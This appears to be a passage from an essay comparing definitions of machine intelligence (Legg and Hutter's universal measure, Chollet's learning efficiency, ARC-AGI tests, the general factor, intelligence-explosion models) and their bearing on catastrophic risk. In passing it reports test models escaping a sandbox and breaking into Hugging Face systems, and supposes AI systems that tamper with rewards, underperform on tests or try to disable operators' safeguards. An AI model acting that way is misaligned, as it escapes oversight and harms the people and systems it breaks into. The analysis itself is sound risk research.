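If intelligence means performance on human tasks, machines can clearly have it, at least in large part, and having it doesn't determine their goals. Even social cognition, which includes knowing how to respond appropriately, is compatible with bad goals, as skilled swindlers show. This definition is much less informative about whether a system's intelligence would grow or give it power. A system can gain points for recognising rhythms without getting better at designing AI, and a high total score doesn't show whether the points come from abilities that could be used against people.

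Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, and list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a dangerous new pathogen. "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks. "Self-sustaining AI" could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. "Recursive AI" could do all the research needed to create much better AI, without human help. None of these would need to understand a film or sing in time, as AGI would under their definition.

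Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety tests because of this danger, but left it to customers to decide whether Astra was AGI. Two months earlier, OpenAI models in testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Contracts or safety rules that took effect only once a system counted as AGI could come too late for such cases.

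Comparing a system with people also doesn't show how far it exceeds them. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. Percentiles have the same ceiling. A program that reads slightly faster than the fastest person in the sample outperforms 100 percent of the sample, and so does one that reads a million times faster. The Superhuman level in DeepMind's older framework at least shows that a system is better than everyone, but not by how much.

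The list leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention producing images directly and sensing distance with lasers, and they expect future systems to develop other abilities that don't fit their ten faculties. The abilities that matter most for power may be more mundane. A system that exactly matched one well-educated adult would be no great threat by itself, since few well-educated adults could take over a country. But a company can run 100,000 copies of a program day and night and give all of them any skill that one of them has learned, and each copy would still get the same score as the original.

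## Intelligence as achieving goals and as learning efficiently

Scores based on human abilities depend on a chosen list of tasks, and they are of little use for measuring a system that is better than every person. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without such a list. One approach measures how well a system achieves goals across all kinds of environments. Another measures how little knowledge and practice it needs to acquire new skills. The two approaches often give similar results, but the results can differ for a system that knows a great deal and learns slowly, which is how many people would describe a language model.

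### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common. They summarized these common features as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula.

Legg and Hutter needed a way to give a goal to any agent, including one that can't understand instructions. People train dogs by rewarding them with food, and the formula uses the same idea. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the agent gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent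 agent will eventually notice and change its guess. They think almost any game, problem or test fits this format.

The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and simpler ones count for more. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58.

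The complexity of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula:

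Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum (Σ) of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K(μ)).

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5. A specialist gets full reward in one and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the possible reward everywhere:

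| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **0.20** |

The specialist wins because it happens to excel in the simplest environment. With infinitely many environments, specialists usually do much worse. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because chess is fairly complex and the program can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that just records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. That learner looks only one step ahead. On a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom might earn a little reward, climbing none, and sliding down 16 times as much as resting. The learner would climb only by accident, while an agent that looks two steps ahead would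 climb to get the larger reward.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and drops those that its experience contradicts. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can compute the complexity of every string.

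A real program could still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for a long initial period in a table. It could do anything afterwards, because little reward would be left to earn. This is Block's look-up table again, but Legg and Hutter don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. On this definition, machines can in principle be intelligent.

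### Choosing the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. Suppose that on a different machine, environment A has a complexity of 5 and environment C a complexity of 2. The specialist's score falls from 0.25 to 1/32, or about 0.03, and the generalist's stays at 0.20. The generalist now ranks above the specialist, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translation program, so switching machines changes complexity by at most the length of the translator. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a million bits. But complexity is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, so three bits changed A's weight by a factor of eight, and 100 bits could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter still expected the choice between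 *simple* reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly things can go if the choice of prior is unrestricted. A prior here is the weights an agent gives to environments before it has any experience. For any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a prior that gives great weight to an environment where an agent that ever departs from the policy gets no further reward. An AIXI with this "dogmatic prior" follows the policy as long as it expects even a modest reward from doing so, because departing from it seems too dangerous. It therefore never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards.

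This version of AIXI can score close to the lowest possible when an ordinary reference machine is used, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the highest if the machine is chosen to favor it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a reference machine.

They call their rigged machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one to test a real system. But defining what makes a machine natural is difficult. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that this method produces no stable ranking. So the formula's definition of intelligence still depends on human judgement. Someone must decide which environments count as simple, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide how many points to give each ability.

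Others object to using simplicity at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The definition is also hard to apply to questions about risk because people live in only one of these environments. If the shortest description of our world were 1,000 bits long, an agent that failed completely in it would lose at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of a point, so a high score doesn't guarantee power over people. An agent that did well in most simple environments would probably be good at finding patterns, and our world has plenty of them, but the definition doesn't include this further argument about what else the agent could do.

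Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so any practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) describe it as "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. In an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, people or programs continue sequences such as *a, d, g, j*, with questions graded by a computable version of complexity. The test's weakness is that test-takers predict but never act. A later proposal by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, listed by the AGI Society, generates interactive environments and is meant to suit agents of very different abilities and speeds.

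### Rewards from outside

In this framework, the agent always tries to get reward, but the environment determines what earns it. One environment might reward curing patients and another poisoning them. An agent with a high score would do well in both. The definition therefore leaves open what goals an intelligent agent pursues, as the argument for catastrophic risk requires.

Leike and Hutter point out that replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns an agent that maximises reward into one that minimises it. Getting the lowest possible score is therefore as hard as getting the highest, and the lowest-scoring agent is as good at avoiding reward as AIXI is at getting it.

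An agent scores well on this measure only if it pursues the goals the tester has set, so a brilliant system that ignored rewards and calculated digits of pi would score poorly. Developers could likewise underestimate a system's intelligence if it was not trying to do well on their tests.

None of this is evidence for the orthogonality thesis, which needs arguments about which minds are possible. Legg and Hutter placed goals outside the agent to make their measure general. They admit this is artificial, since the pain of touching something hot, for example, arises inside a person. But a perfect agent with complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They therefore assume that the agent can't interfere with its rewards, though a machine with great power over the real world might well be able to.

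Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as prediction and steering is similar to this one but less formal. To earn reward, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to and choose the ones that lead to the outcome it wants. Separating these two abilities makes the role of goals clearer. Two excellent engineers predicting whether a bridge will hold should reach similar answers, because only one answer is correct. But excellent drivers with different destinations in mind can steer the same car to different cities without either being mistaken about anything.

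Steering doesn't require an external reward, so the system that calculates pi would count as intelligent. That makes the definition a better fit for worries about machines with goals that nobody chose. But it is harder to turn into a measurement, because an observer must work out where a system is heading before judging how well it steers. The observer can't just assume that the system was heading wherever it ended up, because then a stone rolling downhill would count as steering perfectly.

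### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that measuring performance, however broadly, measures the wrong thing, because developers can produce skill without intelligence by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough data, it could master almost any video game, but it could not then play a different one.

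His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat some of the world's best players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The system could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes:

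skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows about the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how much a good solution to the final test must differ from the simplest one that worked during practice. If the test only repeats the practice problems, this difficulty is zero, and even a perfect result adds nothing to the system's intelligence score. The full formula averages over many tasks and gives more weight to those that people value more.

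A simplified calculation, with equal generalisation difficulty and everything measured in rounds of practice, shows the effect. Two systems start with knowledge worth 10 rounds, and both eventually get 80 percent of answers right. The fast learner needs 10 more rounds, and the slow learner needs 100:

- Fast learner: 80 / (10 + 10) = 4
- Slow learner: 80 / (10 + 100) ≈ 0.7

They are equally skilled, but the fast learner is more than five times as intelligent. A program with knowledge equivalent to 1,000 rounds might get every answer right without practising. It would be the best of the three at the task, but it would be the least intelligent because it would score only 100 / 1,000 = 0.1.

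Chollet uses the same idea of complexity as Legg and Hutter, but he doesn't treat the simplest rule as the intelligent choice. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true." One of the shortest rules that fits both examples is that numbers above zero are true. If the next number, −0.1, is also labeled "true," that rule fails. A longer program that remembered both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled it correctly. The shortest summary of past examples can therefore leave out information needed for later ones. This doesn't refute Occam's razor, since it is easy to invent cases in which the simple rule wins.

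He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. A score has to refer to a chosen range of tasks, and he thinks the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can currently use. The two definitions are closer on goals, since his model assumes that the system is trying to become skilled and doesn't explain why.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, grants that learning quickly is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter give the example of a child who may learn faster than an adult but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. Many people would want to know the purpose of the question before saying which of them is more intelligent. Chollet wouldn't necessarily object, because he offers his definition as a useful target for research, not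 as the only correct one.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Along with his definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles involve no language and rely only on ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, so that solvers start with roughly equal prior knowledge. These include the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be inside one another.

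The puzzles stayed difficult for AI systems for an unusually long time. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-coded operations. Making language models larger helped little. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 percent by training further on each puzzle's own examples during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then became the first language models to make substantial progress.

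ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. A month later, one version of o3 scored about 3 percent, compared with 60 percent for an average person, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24 percent.

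Leading models later improved, but the foundation suspects that some of the improvement came from practice on similar puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes in its reasoning (3 for green and 6 for magenta), although its instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions. On Chollet's definition, such practice adds experience as well as skill, so a higher score need not mean more intelligence.

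*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes to finish each level, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If people need 10 actions to finish a level and a system needs 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1 percent, for that level. Later levels, which depend on what the player learned in earlier ones, count for more.

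The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person could not necessarily finish every one. Even so, AI models were far behind people at launch, when the highest-scoring of the four leading models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.5 percent.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Less than six months later the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter". The games were the same, but the model's memory between moves was different. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. With the adapter, OpenAI's software also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

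The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing the same settings shows how much memory mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The foundation originally planned to keep special software off its official leaderboard because such software can contain its designers' solutions. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper, describes an extreme case in which Opus 4.6 used software that researchers had built around a few of the public games. Its score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The provider adapter is a much smaller concern because it manages memory for long conversations of any kind. ARC Prize now publishes both the higher score, which is the better guide to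 what Astra can do as OpenAI designed it to run, and the lower one, which is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

Astra was also efficient by the test's own measure. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the model a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns to solve new environments.

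People were still far cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The people in the foundation's tests earned about $13 for each game they attempted, and the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Chollet's 2019 paper allows efficiency to be measured by computation, time, energy or risk, and how efficient Astra looks beside people depends heavily on which measure is used.

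The action count also starts only when the game does, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as practice. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar private games that are meant to make prior knowledge useless, rather than measuring it. This is sensible, but a score can't show how many similar games a developer used in training. The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn new games from very little play, and weaker evidence about how efficiently it turns all its experience into skill.

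ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and each action has a predictable effect, unlike most situations people deal with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that the whole series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Success on one version didn't carry over to the next, which gives this criticism some support. But the tests' history also makes it risky to predict that machines will stay bad at whatever the next version tests.

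### Adapting with limited resources

In 1995 the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". A doctor in an emergency, for example, can't wait for every test result or read every relevant paper before deciding, and on Wang's view intelligence is for making decisions like this. AIXI, the most intelligent agent on Legg and Hutter's definition, has unlimited time to consider every possible future, so it would hardly count as intelligent on Wang's.

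The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and emphasises how efficiently a system adapts. He argues that it makes no sense to measure the intelligence of software separately from the hardware that runs it and its environment. Leike and Hutter's result illustrates his point, because the same agent can perform very well or very badly depending on the machine that interprets it.

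Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence should not include resource limits. They argue that if every real system has limits, there is no need to mention them. They also argue that if someone discovered a much more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the highly capable machines built with it unintelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

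The example of the rat is persuasive for judging danger. Needing a power station to outwit its operators would not make a system any safer. But Wang and Bennett are right that resources affect what a system can achieve in practice. A machine that needs a power station can't run a million copies of itself or hide on a stolen laptop.

### Knowing much and learning slowly

We can imagine two systems, an expert and a novice. The expert has learned nearly everything people have written about chemistry, law and computer security, but needs 100 attempts to learn anything really new. The novice knows about as much as someone leaving school, but learns almost anything in 10 attempts.

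Chollet's definition favours the novice. Legg and Hutter's doesn't favour either system in general, because the expert gets more reward in environments it already understands and the novice gets more in unfamiliar ones. Their measure penalises slow learning, since an agent misses rewards while it makes mistakes, but it doesn't penalise knowledge, so an expert that knew enough about enough environments would score higher. Wang and Bennett would probably also favour the novice, because they care less about what a system knows than about how it copes when its knowledge runs out.

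Real systems have resembled the expert. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that a system can beat educated adults at tasks that depend on knowledge while scoring near the bottom on the new kinds of reasoning that ARC-AGI tests. This was a fair description of o3 in April 2025, but it does not fit Astra, at least in games.

Slow learning is less of a handicap for a machine than for a person. If a machine needs 100 attempts to learn a task but can practise in a simulation that runs 1,000 times faster than real life, all 100 take less time than one real attempt. A machine also may not need to learn anything new to do harm, since many cyberattacks use known methods against people who haven't updated their software.

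However, some attempts can't be repeated or simulated. A system that tried to disable its operators' safeguards and failed would alert them, and they might not give it another chance. Its success would then depend on how few attempts it needs, which Chollet's definition and the action counts in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to measure.

Under either definition, an intelligent system might not be good at improving itself. Legg and Hutter treat designing better AI as one environment among infinitely many, and Chollet treats it as one task among all those that matter to people. The expert might already know most of the engineering but have few original ideas, while the novice would first have to learn the field. ARC Prize is now considering how to test self-improvement and open-ended invention, which its games don't measure.

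Tests of performance and tests of learning are therefore useful for different decisions. A company that wants to know whether a model can break into its network this week should test what the model can already do. Anyone who plans to rely on the same defences for years also needs to know how quickly the model could learn to get around them.

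## Whether intelligence is general and a single quantity

Deciding whether a knowledgeable system that learns slowly is more intelligent than an ignorant one that learns fast requires putting both on one scale. The argument for catastrophic risk seems to need such a scale too, because it treats intelligence as something a system can have more and more of. It also treats intelligence as general, so that a machine that is good at designing AI would be good at much else. These assumptions are separate, because a system could be good at many tasks by having many different abilities, with no single quantity behind them.

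### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was about to leave his research post at Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His main example was chess, where playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have the memory for it. He also said that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what a cat can do.

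Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, means success in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns from. But he wrote that brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", with an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

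Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines isn't enough to show that human intelligence is general. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but it can't necessarily find the right program for a new problem. A new laptop, for example, is universal but doesn't learn. The 747 is better evidence of generality. Designing aircraft played no part in our ancestors' survival, so abilities that evolved for other purposes must have carried over to a very different problem.

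LeCun's example also looks weaker if we count the tools a system can use. Humans play chess worse than computers do, but humans built the computers. A language model that plays chess poorly can likewise run the chess engine Stockfish, so a gap in a system's own abilities doesn't always limit what it can achieve.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues set out his side of the dispute at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do, so humans count as general by definition. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are so much worse. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle "only a tiny sliver of possible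 problems".

Some researchers want a definition of AI's ultimate goal to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they think the existing definitions fail. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't achievable, because no finite system could do well in so many environments. They also think the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues isn't consistent, because it equates generality with the breadth of human abilities, and that the one in OpenAI's charter isn't measurable, because the list of valuable work keeps growing.

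Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. A system with SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but it drops the word "general" and the comparison with human learners. They expect specialised systems to do best, as AlphaFold did at predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a single system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match a specialist at either. Where a job needs several skills, engineers can combine specialised systems.

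They also doubt that language models are the best route, because errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a fatal mistake, a 10,000-word text has about a 1 in 22,000 chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. But this calculation assumes that nothing catches mistakes. Reasoning models can backtrack from a dead end, and a program such as a proof checker can reject a faulty step before the model builds on it.

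SAI is at least as broad as the concepts it is meant to replace. With enough practice, a system that could learn to beat people at anything people do would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so someone still has to choose which tasks count. If a group of specialized systems can do everything a general system can, the group may be just as dangerous. It might be easier to control, for instance because people could withhold one of the systems, but that depends on how engineers connect them.

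### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with a theorem that Hassabis also accepts. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average across every possible problem. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples.

Suppose a panel has three switches, each of which either turns on a lamp or does nothing. There are eight possible panels. Someone tries the first two switches, and both turn on the lamp. Two of the eight panels fit this evidence, one in which the third switch works and one in which it doesn't. If all eight were equally likely to begin with, the third switch has a 50 percent chance of working. The same would be true if the first two had failed. Under this assumption, trying the first two switches doesn't help predict the third, so a learner that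 expects patterns to continue will do no better than one that expects them to break.

The conclusion depends on treating all eight panels as equally likely. An electrician knows that the switches on a real panel usually all work, or all fail when a fuse blows, so she can learn a lot about the third switch from the first two. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that every possible rule is equally likely, and it counts only cases the learner has not seen.

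Almost all possible rules have no pattern. Consider rules that answer yes or no to each string of 20 binary digits. There are 1,048,576 such strings, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. But there are fewer than 2^10,001 programs of up to 10,000 bits, so fewer than one rule in 2^1,000,000 has a description that short. Rules with short descriptions therefore have almost no weight in the theorem's average. They are common in the world people live in, because objects keep their shapes and the laws of physics don't change from day to day. A method that exploits such regularities can beat its rivals almost everywhere that matters to us. This advantage is offset by poor performance in worlds where patterns break as soon as a learner notices them.

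*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this dependence on the world. It argues that the claim that a system is general is undefined, rather than false, unless one specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and the available time, memory and computation. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the argument for catastrophic risk much, because the relevant tasks are those that arise on Earth when a system pursues a goal and people try to stop it.

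Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is an AGI. He concludes that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they rely on a system certifying its own generality. Developers improve models without such a certificate by testing a new model on a sample of problems and keeping it if it does better than the old one. An AI system could do the same.

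Goldfeder and colleagues argue less formally that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. Someone who learns algebra once can use it in physics, accounting and engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but point out that training on one task can also harm performance on another. How much different abilities have in common is a factual question, and test scores provide some evidence about it.

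### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every varied set of mental tests. People with large vocabularies, for example, are better than average at rotating shapes in their heads. Factor analysis can summarise these correlations by giving each person a single number, the general factor or *g*. In a broad set of tests, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences in people's scores.

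In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different mental tests can be correlated even if brains don't contain different amounts of some general mental power. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes that vary independently of each other, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

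Abilities might also become correlated because they help each other grow. Reading teaches children new words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed mathematically that such mutual help can produce a general factor among abilities that start out independent.

### The general factor in language models

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI. In 2023, David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 language models on a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

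Part of the difference probably comes from which models and tests the researchers included. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size is strongly correlated with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, a sample that mixes tiny language models with enormous ones will produce a large general factor, because the larger ones do better on most tests. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals, so they aren't independent examples.

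Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model one number based on many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50 percent. If *s*(*C* − *D*) is 2, it should score 88 percent. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests if enough of the tests overlap. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The zero is therefore arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so GPT-5 cannot be called 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

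The formula assigns each model a single capability by assumption. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed the benchmark scores without that assumption and found a second pattern, which he called "Claudiness". Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. He also asked whether scores rise together because skills generalise or because developers work on every benchmark at once.

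The reason test scores in different subjects rise together matters for predicting what happens when AI systems do AI research, though not for predicting a model's next test score. If the scores have a common cause, a research system could raise them all by improving that cause. If they rise together because companies buy training data for each subject, the system would have to repeat much of the work for each one.

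### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines could improve themselves without limit. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

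Good's definition guarantees that the first machine is better than people at designing machines, but not that each later improvement is as large as the one before. In 2010, Chalmers made the further assumption explicit that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 73rd is about 1,000 times as intelligent as the first. But if the improvements shrink by half each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

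Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction. The numerator is the effort that goes into improving the system, and the denominator is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort increases with its intelligence. A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*a*

The left side is how fast intelligence, *I*, increases. The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and the exponent *a* determines how much each gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. If effort is proportional to intelligence, *a* is 1 when the difficulty never changes, 0.5 when the difficulty rises with the square root of intelligence, and 2 when each advance makes the next one proportionally easier.

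Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year. The time that intelligence takes to double is then:

| Exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* = 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| *a* = 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| *a* = 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

With an exponent of 0.5, *I* = (1 + *t*/2)², which is about 12 after five years. With an exponent of 1, *I* = e^*t*, which is about 148 after five years. With an exponent of 2, *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after one year. No real system can become infinitely intelligent, so something the equation leaves out must eventually slow the growth.

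These results also depend on how one measures intelligence. With an exponent of 1, *I* grows exponentially, but its natural logarithm increases by the same amount every year, even though the machines are identical. We can't determine which scale is correct from an index with an arbitrary zero. It is more useful to ask how long a system would take to do research that would occupy people for ten years, because time doesn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence.

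### A second input

Better AI systems also require chips, electricity and experiments. Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, since today's models don't simply rewrite themselves. A company uses its models, staff and data centres to train a successor, and not all of these improve when the model does.

Let *K* be the amount of research that the available chips can support, and suppose that progress depends on whichever of intelligence and chips is scarcer:

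d*I*/d*t* = *c* × min(*I*, *K*)

If *K* stays at 4, intelligence grows exponentially for about 17 months, until it also reaches 4. After that it increases by only 4 a year. After five years it is about 18 instead of 148, and after ten years it is about 38 instead of 22,000. Building more chips would raise the limit, but only as fast as factories and power stations allow.

Taking the minimum is the strictest assumption, because it means that more intelligence can't make up for a lack of chips. In practice, a better researcher can choose more informative experiments or find a way to run them on smaller models. One of the main disagreements about how fast an intelligence explosion could be is over how far intelligence can substitute for computing power.

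### Whether only a single quantity can feed on itself

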